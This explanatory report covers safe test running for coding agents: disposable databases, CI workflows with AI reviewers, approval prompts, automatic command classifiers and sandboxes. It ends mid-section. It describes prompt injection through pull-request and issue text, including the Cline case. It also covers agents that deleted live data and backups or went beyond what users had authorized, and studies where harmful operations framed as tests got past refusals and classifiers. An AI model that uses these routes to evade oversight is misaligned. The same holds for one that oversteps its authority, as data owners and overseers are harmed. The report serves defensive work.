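The safest database for a test is one that a script creates just before the run and deletes afterwards, with its own password and only made-up data. Tests can then erase everything in it without losing real data. Many teams run such a database in a container on the developer's machine.

The account that creates shadow databases shouldn't have rights over anything valuable. For the database systems MySQL and MariaDB, Prisma shows how to limit the account to creating and deleting databases whose names begin with `prisma_migrate_shadow_db_`. For PostgreSQL, the account needs either permission to create databases or full administrator rights. Giving an agent that kind of account on the production server would undo much of the benefit.

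Test code should also check which database it is connected to before erasing anything. It could require a local database whose name ends in `_test`, and stop otherwise. Such a check would probably have saved Lemos's data. It belongs in the code that does the erasing, because the command that starts the tests doesn't show the database's address.

Requiring proof that a database is disposable is better than looking for signs that it is production. A list of forbidden addresses will miss any that nobody thought to add. Comparing two connection strings can also fail, because the same database can have more than one address. A stronger method is to write a marker into each disposable database when creating it, and to refuse to erase any database without one.

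### Backups that the agent can't delete

Backups made a large difference in these cases. Kudish recovered from backups, and the developer with the Supabase database recovered much of the site, partly from backups. The two Railway users had none that the company could restore. Railway advised both to turn on backups in case it happened again.

A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. In March 2026, the course creator Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to a new server with help from Claude Code. The agent ran commands that deleted the live system and its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). This work wasn't a test, but a wrong command during a test could do the same if the agent's credentials allowed it to delete both the system and the backups. Backups should belong to a separate account that neither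 the agent nor the developer uses for everyday work.

Restoring a nightly backup can still lose most of a day's orders. Some databases can keep a continuous record of changes, which lets an administrator restore the state from just before the wipe. This would suit a case like Wisp's, where the session file showed the exact second of the wipe. The administrator would also have to deal with anything users had added since, such as the three new accounts.

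Wisp's checklist includes confirming when the last successful backup took place. This is useful, but a recent backup may still be missing tables, and nobody may know how to restore it. A team can find out by restoring it to a spare server and looking for a few known orders. Restoring a backup can overwrite the database that receives it, so the connection string needs as much care here as in any other test.

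## Why are automated test pipelines a special case?

In most of the cases so far, a developer chose to start an agent on a particular project. Continuous integration (CI) servers instead build and test code automatically whenever someone proposes a change, and on a public project that person can be a stranger. The server may also hold keys for publishing the software, so an attacker who gets code to run there may be able to reach everyone who installs the next release.

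On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, an outsider works in a fork, a personal copy of a repository. The outsider then opens a pull request asking the project's maintainers to accept the changes. Files called workflows list the commands to run and the events that trigger them. GitHub runs these commands on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.

### An outside pull request, step by step

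Suppose the shop's developer publishes the order-handling code as an open-source package, and a stranger opens a pull request that adds another date format. GitHub starts a runner, and the workflow copies the stranger's version of the code onto it. The workflow then installs the dependencies, runs a linter (a static analysis tool that checks for likely mistakes and untidy style), builds the package and runs the tests.

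An AI reviewer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, may work on the same pull request. In the setup Microsoft (2026) describes, the harness on the runner collects the pull request's title, description, comments and changed lines, and puts them into the model's prompt. The model's review then appears as a comment on the pull request. Some projects also let the agent run commands, edit files or open its own pull requests. Much of the text in the prompt comes from the stranger, who can therefore attempt prompt injection even if the submitted code never runs.

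The stranger also controls many files that can start code on the runner.

| What the stranger can change | How it can cause code to run |
|---|---|
| Tests and their setup files | The test command runs them. |
| Makefiles and other build scripts | The build command runs whatever they contain. |
| Dependency lists | The installer downloads the packages they name, and some packages run code during installation. |
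| Linter settings | Some linters load extensions named in the settings, and an extension is a program. |
| The workflow file | With some triggers, GitHub uses the stranger's version. |
| Titles, descriptions and comments | A model may follow instructions in them, or a badly written workflow may paste them into a shell command. |

The linter is the easiest of these to overlook, because people use linters to examine code without running it.

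The whole job has to run without secrets, including the steps after the tests. Code that runs during installation can alter programs that a later step uses, so an attacker could still steal a key that the workflow supplies only to the last step.

### The outsider's permissions and the project's

GitHub has two triggers with similar names, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. If a pull request comes from a fork, a workflow started by `pull_request` runs with an outsider's permissions. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the workflow gets a read-only token for the repository and no other secrets. GitHub can therefore safely use even the outsider's version of the workflow file. A malicious test could waste computing time, but it would have no credentials for changing the project.

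A workflow started by `pull_request_target` runs with the project's permissions, so its token can change the repository and it can use the project's secrets. To make this safe, GitHub takes both the workflow file and the code from the project's main branch, so by default no code from the pull request runs. GitHub (2021) introduced this trigger because a read-only token made it very difficult to label pull requests or comment on them automatically.

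The danger begins when a maintainer adds a line that fetches the stranger's code and a later step runs that code. Maintainers often do this because some of their tests need a password. The change makes those tests work, but everything in the table above then runs with the project's token and secrets.

*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization* (Fiedler and Larson, 2026) describes several attacks on Python packages that began this way. Fiedler and Larson, who both work on security at the Python Software Foundation, write that the maintainers "weren't careless", since the unsafe version of a workflow is only one line away from the safe one. The attack behind the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 began with a workflow in another project, the security scanner Trivy. Three weeks after attackers exploited that workflow, the compromised scanner exposed a token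 that let them publish LiteLLM.

Workflows that start when someone posts a comment also run with the project's permissions. In April 2026, a workflow in the project elementary-data put comment text directly into a shell script. An attacker posted a comment that ran as a command, and used the workflow's token to add a malicious file and trigger a release. The project's release system then published the malware.

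GitHub tightened its defaults in 2026. In June, the standard tool for copying code onto a runner began blocking common ways of fetching a fork's code into a privileged workflow (GitHub, 2026). GitHub then postponed its plan to block the privileged trigger by default in public repositories by a month, to December 2 (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). It scheduled two trial blocks of two hours each in November so maintainers could see what would break.

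These changes address the most common mistake, but maintainers can still allow the trigger, the default block doesn't cover private repositories, and a workflow can fetch a stranger's code in ways that the copying tool doesn't check.

### Why an AI reviewer makes this harder

An AI reviewer needs a key to call the model. The example workflow in *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, Anthropic's guide to its GitHub Action, uses the safe trigger and takes this key from the project's secrets. With that trigger, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks of a public project, so the review presumably can't run on strangers' changes. A maintainer who wants those changes reviewed may be tempted to switch to the privileged trigger.

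Anthropic advises against using the action that way. As of July 2026, it still warned users to review only trusted changes, and it recommends requiring a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any external contributor. GitHub describes this approval as one of the limits on the safe trigger, so a project that switches to the privileged trigger shouldn't count on it.

Anthropic's help page *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* recommends the action for all repositories with production code and doesn't repeat the warning. That advice is reasonable for a company where only employees open pull requests, but someone who follows only the help page on a public project could miss the most important restriction.

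Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for AI workflows, which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An AI that reviews strangers' code always has untrusted input, and it has to communicate to post its review, so its tools shouldn't be able to reach any secrets.

Keeping the model key away from the model is difficult because the harness needs the key, even though the model doesn't. Anthropic's action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands and run those commands in a sandbox. But Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside these protections and could read the key. Anthropic blocked this in May 2026.

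### How one customer's code endangered the others

The company CodeRabbit runs an AI service that reviews pull requests on its own servers. In January 2025, researchers at Kudelski Security found that they could run code on those servers. Amiet (2025) published the details in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* in August, long after the company had fixed the problem.

Amiet signed up for a free trial and had CodeRabbit review a pull request in a private test repository. Besides using a model, CodeRabbit ran static analysis tools on the code, including Rubocop, a Ruby linter. The pull request contained Rubocop settings that named an extension. Rubocop loaded the extension on a production server, and the extension sent the server's environment variables to the researchers.

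The variables included keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a database password, and the private key that CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub. Customers had allowed CodeRabbit to read and change their code, so anyone with the GitHub key could do the same, even in private repositories.

Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million. That figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes repositories on other platforms, where the GitHub key wouldn't have worked. Still, more than 80,000 GitHub accounts and organizations had installed the service, and many had probably connected several repositories. The researchers tried the key on only a few installations.

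CodeRabbit's model had reviewed the same pull request and correctly warned of a critical security risk, but the linter ran the code regardless of the model's findings.

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled Rubocop within an hour and replaced the exposed credentials within three. Within twelve hours it had moved Rubocop into the sandbox it already used for its other tools. It said that leaving Rubocop outside the sandbox had been an oversight, and that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data or exploited the flaw maliciously.

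A shared review service puts customers at risk even if they have configured everything correctly, because one key works for all of them and the same servers handle everyone's code. An attacker can become a customer and open a malicious pull request in their own project, where the other customers will never see it. To attack a project's own CI, the attacker would first have to find a project with an unsafe workflow.

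Such a service needs a key like this somewhere, but it can keep the key off any machine that runs customers' code. Amiet argues that it is hopeless to try to block every way customers could run code through dozens of changing tools. A service should assume that customers can run code, and it should give the tools no secrets and limit the tools' network access.

CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* describes further measures, including alerts for unexpected network activity and a separate encryption key for each customer's stored code. Customers can't easily check these measures from outside, but they can limit their exposure by connecting only the repositories they want reviewed. Narrow permissions also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. CodeRabbit had no permission to change workflow files, so a thief with its key couldn't simply have rewritten a customer's workflow to steal more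 secrets.

Tools that run on a project's own runner can also spread an attack if many projects download them from the same place. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a flaw in Anthropic's action that, in the worst case, could have let an attacker add malicious code to the action's repository. Projects that use the action could then have received that code.

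### How an AI workflow exposed Cline's publishing token

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the problem to a workflow that its developers had added in December to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. The workflow had Claude read each issue and let it run shell commands. Since anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, an attacker could put a prompt injection in the title and run arbitrary code on the runner.

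As precautions, Cline had let the workflow read the code but not change it, and had run it on a temporary machine. However, the workflow shared a cache with the one that published nightly releases. A cache stores files from one run to speed up later ones. An attacker who controlled the sorting workflow could replace the cached files, and the release workflow would then run them with access to the publishing keys.

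The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January, but Cline didn't act until he made the report public on 9 February. The company then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. However, it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one didn't appear on the page staff used to check.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool with an added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the computer of anyone who installed that version. Cline took about eight hours to publish a corrected version and revoke the token.

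The damage was small because the intruder chose a harmless program, but the same access would have allowed malware. Cline doesn't identify the intruder or establish exactly when the token was stolen. It checked the other releases published since December and found no unauthorized ones.

Cline has dropped the AI sorting workflows and says any replacement will have no shell access. It has also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. GitHub now gives workflows started by `pull_request_target` read-only access to the main branch's cache by default, which blocks a similar attack through a pull request.

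### Defences and their costs

The most valuable defence is to keep secrets out of every job that runs external code, because this works even when the maintainer, the model and the linter all miss the attack. The main drawback is that these jobs can't run tests that need a login. Machado, in *Testing external contributions using GitHub Actions secrets*, calls this one of the most significant challenges for open-source projects, since complex online services are hard to imitate in a test.

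2i2c's *TIL* describes a compromise in which the group created a read-only token with few permissions and gave outside pull requests access to it, assuming the token might become public. The group still considered this "kinda risky". A project can also postpone tests that need a login until a maintainer has accepted the change, but will then find some failures late.

Machado's solution is to have a maintainer approve each run before the job receives its secrets, using a GitHub feature called environments. This lets the tests use real services, but it takes volunteers' time and makes contributors wait. The maintainer has to check the setup files, dependency lists and linter settings as carefully as the main code, because any malicious line they miss will run with access to the secrets. They also have to check again whenever the contributor changes something.

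A familiar account name is weak evidence that a change is safe. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reported that attackers had used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. GitHub now holds suspicious runs automatically, but a repository owner still has to decide whether to approve them (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*). Projects can also let people contribute code without letting them start workflows (GitHub, 2026), which limits what a stolen account can do but requires someone else to start those runs.

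Running tests and publishing in separate jobs reduces the need to trust the code being tested. In GitHub Security Lab's example, one workflow builds a stranger's code without access to secrets and saves the results to a file. A second workflow, which can write to the repository, reads the file and posts a comment. It must never run anything in the file, since the stranger's code could have written it. Maintainers have to write and understand two workflows instead of one. If they also stop the publishing job from using a shared cache, as Cline did, releases take longer to build.

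Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use stolen credentials. Cline's publishing workflow now authenticates to npm for each release, so there is no permanent npm token to steal or forget to delete. LiteLLM has adopted Trusted Publishers, a similar system for PyPI. These systems take some work to set up and make releases depend on the CI service.

Short-lived tokens don't help if the attacker controls the publishing process itself, as in the elementary-data attack. At CodeRabbit, the tokens for individual customers were short-lived, but the researchers had the private key that could create new ones. Only the job that publishes should be able to request a publishing token.

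Running each test job on a fresh machine prevents a malicious test from leaving something behind for the next run. GitHub's runners are normally temporary, but some projects use their own computers, perhaps because their tests need special hardware. Those computers may keep files between runs and have access to an internal network. Resetting them each time takes extra work, and the project has to download and install its dependencies again. Any cache it keeps to avoid reinstalling them needs the same protection as the machine. Cline's runner was temporary, but that didn't protect the files it shared with the release workflow.

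Small projects have the least time for this work, and some of the controls are less convenient for them. Organizations on GitHub's paid Team and Enterprise plans can turn off dangerous triggers in all their repositories with one policy, but those on the free plan have to do it one repository at a time. Even the Python Software Foundation, which has funded security staff, was still moving its last few repositories off these triggers in November 2026.

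## Can a person or a model screen each command before it runs?

An agent's commands all pass through the harness before they run, so the harness is a natural place to stop a harmful one. A person can refuse to approve the command, the agent's own model can decline to propose it, or a second model acting as a classifier can block it. All three judge a command mostly by its text, but the text of a test command contains very little of the code it starts.

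### What an approval prompt shows

When Claude Code asks the shop's developer to approve a test run, the prompt may contain only the word `pytest`, although the command can run thousands of lines of code. The developer could read all of that code before answering, but then the agent would save very little time.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts for file edits can show the changed lines. People therefore get less useful information about commands, which may have permanent effects, than about edits, which they can usually undo.

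*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

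The same command can also be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. If someone has written the project's Makefile differently, the same command can delete the source code and its history. *Approval Laundering* (2026) found that what runs can also differ from what a person approved, so an approval request can mislead.

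### How carefully people read

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and 97% by August. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. More tellingly, Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. People may have more to disagree with in a plan, but they clearly read some of what the agent shows them.

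Anthropic tested whether people stop a plainly dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with such a command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer on a live shop. Anthropic was also about to make auto mode the default, and the testers' poor results supported that decision. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

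In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could increase both the number of problems they hear of and the number of requests they approve.

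Many people avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which covers any Python program.

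A harness with an option to remember approvals can make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired of being asked. Asking less often would probably help more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and compares two hypothetical reviewers, one who gets five requests and one who has reached the three-hundredth. The second has more chances to stop an attack but is more likely to approve it out of habit.

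### What agents refuse and what they run

Models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, which could protect the user even if nobody reads the prompts. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) studied how well this works when the dangerous operation is part of a test.

The researchers took risky operations from RedCode, an existing benchmark with 25 scenarios involving areas such as files, networks and operating systems. Some operations were given as code and others were described in words. They first asked each agent directly to perform an operation, then presented the same operation as a step in a routine testing job. If the agent refused or failed, they revised the request up to twice. Each attempt ran in a fresh container. The researchers counted an operation as carried out only if the records of commands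 and file changes showed that it had happened, regardless of what the agent wrote.

| Agent and form of the operation | Refused: asked directly | Refused: within a testing job | Carried out: asked directly | Carried out: within a testing job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.1, code | 17% | 2% | 80% | 97% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1, description | 14% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, code | 28% | 8% | 70% | 92% |
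| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, description | 34% | 7% | 61% | 87% |

The study also tested twelve combinations of research frameworks and models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On average, these carried out 44% of the code operations when asked directly and 74% when the operations were part of a testing job. The paper's text gives 44% as the refusal rate, but in its results table 44% is the average share carried out and about 34% is the share refused.

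The testing job made a clear difference, but both commercial agents had already carried out most of the operations when asked directly. Some of these operations were mild, such as listing files or calculating tax, so carrying them out wasn't always a mistake. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may refuse more. However, in the AI Now Institute's demonstration, two models from 2026 detected something wrong with the planted files and still ran the program.

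An agent's written responses are also a poor guide to what it does. In one combination, presenting the operations as tests, without any later revisions, cut refusals from 38% to 8%, but the share of operations carried out rose by less than one percentage point. In most of the cases where the agent no longer refused, it tried and failed. A company that measured safety by counting refusals would have seen a sharp drop, even though the effect on the machine barely changed.

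### What the automatic reviewers check

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review check different commands. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, including shell commands that no narrower rule has approved. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If that decision is to block, it evaluates the command again with written reasoning.

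Codex's reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In one internal sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.

The figures in the table come from the two companies' own tests in spring 2026. The details of Codex's design come from OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
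| Information it receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or the output of its commands | A shortened transcript, which usually includes some of the agent's messages and some command output |
| Harmful actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases where the agent overstepped; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 9.7% of artificial cases where the agent overstepped; 0.7% of artificial prompt injections |
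| Effect on ordinary work | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions | Denied 0.9% of real requests, some perhaps rightly |
| What its maker says | It doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure | It doesn't guarantee security, and testers misled it into approving commands |

These figures can't show which product is safer, because each company wrote its own test. Anthropic's 17% also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

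Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision, and withholds command output because prompt injections usually arrive there. The drawback is that the classifier doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read. It can evaluate a test the agent writes, because the text of the test is part of the agent's actions, but for a test that came with the project, it may receive only the command that starts it. Anthropic's default rules also allow the agent to install any package already on the project's own list, including a malicious one that an attacker has added.

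In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the command as approved by the user. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as to cancel "stale" jobs on a system that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Many of these were file edits, which skip the classifier. The agent sometimes edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items when it couldn't find the usual tool for a task. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The researchers stress that these figures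 aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases close to the boundary. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now receives, for example, the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

The evidence on prompt injection conflicts. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, though, so the test provides very little evidence about how much the classifier adds to the models' own resistance. A few weeks later, the pseudonymous researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported a success rate of 60% to 80% in a small number of attempts with an attack designed for that setup. Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks, so its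 results can't show how auto mode would perform against an attacker who keeps adjusting an attack until it works.

### How small miss rates add up

Even a very good filter will probably let something through if it faces enough harmful commands. Suppose it misses a share *p* of them, and *n* harmful commands arrive independently, meaning that the result for one doesn't affect the chances for the next. The chance of at least one miss is:

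1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a filter misses 1% of harmful commands and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 harmful commands gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance is already 84% after ten harmful commands.

All 200 commands in this example are harmful. If one command in a thousand were harmful, an agent would have to run about 200,000 commands to produce 200 harmful ones. Running that many might take a single developer a very long time, but it wouldn't take long for a company with thousands of agents.

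Real commands aren't fully independent, and this can change the result a lot. Suppose a filter always misses 1% of the *kinds* of harmful command and always catches the rest. If all 200 commands are of one kind chosen at random, there is a 1% chance that all of them get through and a 99% chance that none do. An attacker who can practice against the filter will look for a kind it misses. Misses did cluster in Ji and colleagues' test, where 93% of harmful actions got through when the task was to clean up stored files and 53% when it was to cancel jobs.

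People's mistakes are linked in another way, since each prompt makes them a little less likely to read the next one properly.

A second filter helps less if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught only 6. Having a person check everything auto mode allowed would have cut the share of missed commands from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers and auto mode's classifier were reading the same kind of text, so some commands may have looked harmless to both.

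Both products also limit repeated attempts. After three blocked actions in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user and Codex stops the current turn. If an agent tried only harmful commands and the filter missed 1% of them, the chance of one getting through before the limit was reached would be about 3%. The limit helps against a single persistent agent, but not against an attack spread over many users' sessions.

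### Fixed rules

A fixed rule blocks a whole class of actions without judging each case, so fatigue and persuasion don't affect it. Claude Code applies its users' permission rules before the classifier, and a rule can forbid a command outright. Fixed checks suit dangers that are visible in the command, so checks on package names and sources work well before an installation.

Many rules only match the text of a command, though. If a team forbids `prisma migrate diff`, the agent can't run it directly but may still be able to run it through a test script. Rules that approve commands have the same problem. OpenAI sensibly recommends approving narrow commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, instead of every command that starts with `python`. But `cargo test` still runs whatever code the tests contain.

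Anthropic also has rules it calls hard denies, such as one against sending secrets to an outside service. The classifier should never approve an action that these rules forbid, even if the user asks for it. This removes the most common cause of its mistakes, which is misjudging the user's consent. But the classifier still has to recognize that a command would send secrets out, so applying a hard deny depends partly on its judgment.

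People who can set firm rules for an agent often choose to be asked each time instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who weren't software professionals supervised an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as spending money and deleting things. Some of them set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent then took 148 actions they hadn't requested, 133 of which they had approved when asked. Developers might choose differently, but "ask" is easy to choose and leaves the decision to a tired person. The options that override warnings in database tools have a similar weakness, because an agent can add them itself.

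The firmest rules apply to the effect of a command instead of its wording, as a read-only database account does.

### Which harms screening misses

Screening is most useful when the harm is visible in the command. Auto mode stopped an agent at Anthropic from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed, and another from shutting down hundreds of processors during training runs. It may also have reduced serious accidents in ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of this gap may come from differences in their work. But the study with paid testers found a difference in the same direction, and auto mode is probably safer for most people than prompts they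 don't read.

Screening commands is much less useful when the harm is in the code that a command starts. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but doubts that any version could stop a malicious package that looks like a normal step in running the tests. *Shall We Approve?* provides some evidence for this, using a benchmark of 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project's tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't. Without any approval step, 72% of the tasks ended in harm. A checker based mainly on fixed rules reduced this to 70%, and Claude Code's auto mode reduced it to 63%. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models. Anthropic's own models might do better, but they still couldn't evaluate code they don't receive.

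Making the approver stricter didn't solve the problem. Each task had a matching version in which the tool was harmless, and a stricter approver that lacked information about the tool's effects also blocked 62% of these harmless versions.

The same limit applies to the accidents with live databases, because the command `pytest` looks the same whether it will empty a test database or a live one. Screening also misses helper programs that start when the user trusts a project. In Codex, it misses anything a test does inside the sandbox as well.

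Caper, a system from the same researchers as the benchmark, runs each command before asking for approval. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver objects, Caper restores the snapshot. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code, harm on these tasks fell from 63% to 7%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless twins.

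A program could still evade Caper by doing nothing harmful on the first run and causing damage later. Caper also has to run each command before anyone has judged it, so it needs a sandbox that can contain harmful commands.

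## What must a sandbox for test runs cut off?

A sandbox limits what code can reach in case the code is harmful, so its protection doesn't depend on anyone predicting what a command will do. The shop's developer can then run `pytest` without knowing what is in every library, because a malicious library could steal little and delete nothing important.

The data-analysis tool that NVIDIA's red team attacked shows how hard it is to predict what a filter must block. According to NVIDIA, the tool's maintainers confirmed in November 2024 that they had fixed the original attack, and five days later the red team sent them new ways around the filter. The maintainers also offered an add-on that runs the generated code in a container, which limits the damage regardless of what the code contains.

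The operating system has to enforce a sandbox's limits. A harness can inspect a command before starting it, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the harness can't see or control the programs that the command starts. The operating system handles every request to open a file or make a connection, so its limits also apply to those programs. Anthropic writes that Claude Code's sandbox still applies "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

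According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, agent-written code can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. A sandbox for test runs needs to limit all three, along with computing resources and changes that persist after the run.

### Files

A test needs to read the project's code, the programming language's own files and the installed libraries. It usually also needs to write reports and temporary files to the project folder and a temporary folder. The sandbox should block writes everywhere else. This limit would probably have saved the home directories that agents deleted in the summer of 2026.

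A sandbox must also block changes to some files inside the project folder. Git hooks, editor tasks and the agent's own settings can start programs later, outside the sandbox, so a test that changed them could run code with the developer's full rights. NVIDIA recommends that only the user be able to edit an agent's configuration files, by hand, and that the agent not even be able to ask for approval to change them.

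Reads are harder to restrict than writes because development tools load files from all over the machine. NVIDIA's red team calls blocking writes outside the workspace mandatory, but only recommends blocking reads outside it. Giving writes priority makes sense if the network is closed, because a program that reads a private key can't send it directly to an attacker. But the program can still print the key, and when the agent reads that output, the harness sends it to the company that runs the model. Anthropic warns that a sandbox doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model.

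A test that can write to the project folder can also delete it. Docker's sandbox runs agents in a small virtual machine, but by default the agent works directly on the developer's project folder, and Docker's *Default security posture* states that changes appear on the host immediately. Running tests on a copy is safer. Codex partly protects the project by making the folder with its Git history read-only, so a bad cleanup can destroy uncommitted work but not earlier commits.

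### Network

Most tests need no network access except to a database on the same machine. Installing packages needs a connection, but only to a package registry, and it can happen before the tests start.

The sandbox should block every network connection that isn't explicitly allowed. This prevents a malicious library from sending out stolen files or letting an attacker control the machine remotely. It also stops a badly configured test from reaching the live database. The block should cover private addresses as well as the public internet, so that a test can't reach the company's internal servers. On rented cloud servers, it should also cover the address that gives the server's cloud credentials to any program that requests them.

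If a test needs an outside service, the developer can allow only that address. Anthropic warns that broader permissions, such as allowing github.com, can let a program send data out, since an attacker can have an account there too. NVIDIA also recommends restricting the lookups that turn site names into addresses, because a program can hide data in them.

### Why file and network limits need each other

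If a sandbox blocks writes outside the project but leaves the network open, a malicious library can't damage the developer's other files. It can still read the private keys in the home directory and send them to an attacker. Blocking reads outside the project would protect those keys, but the library could still steal the project's source code and any passwords in its `.env` file.

If the sandbox blocks the network but lets the library write anywhere, a faulty cleanup step can still delete the home directory. The library could also add a line to a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That line would run later, outside the sandbox and with the network on, so allowing unrestricted writes would also defeat the network block.

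### Credentials

A test usually needs only the password to a disposable database. All other credentials should stay outside the sandbox, including access keys in the environment and login files in the home directory. NVIDIA recommends starting with an empty set of credentials and adding only what the task needs, because a list of secrets to remove will miss some. This limit stops a malicious library from stealing a publishing token and a harmless test from logging in to production.

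If a test has to log in to a real service, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key. Claude Code has a feature like this, called masking. The test gets only a placeholder, so code in the sandbox can't steal the key. When the test sends a request to an approved site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

Test code can still use a masked key by sending requests through the proxy. If the key allows deleting customer records, a harmful test can send a request to delete them. Masking therefore works best with a key that has few permissions.

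### Computing resources

Code that an agent has just written often contains mistakes, and some of them make it run forever. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min et al., 2025), which describes Alibaba Cloud's sandbox service, lists endless loops and excessive memory use among the reasons to isolate agents. A sandbox should give a test enough memory and time to finish, but not enough to freeze the developer's computer or run up a large cloud bill.

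On Linux, control groups, a kernel feature, can cap the memory, processor time and number of processes for a group of programs. The cap has to cover the group because a test can start many small processes that are each within a reasonable limit. The run also needs a deadline and a cap on disk space.

File and network limits don't help with any of this. Guillemot's agents filled `/tmp` with gigabytes of leftovers, and sandboxes commonly let tests use that folder.

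### Changes that survive the run

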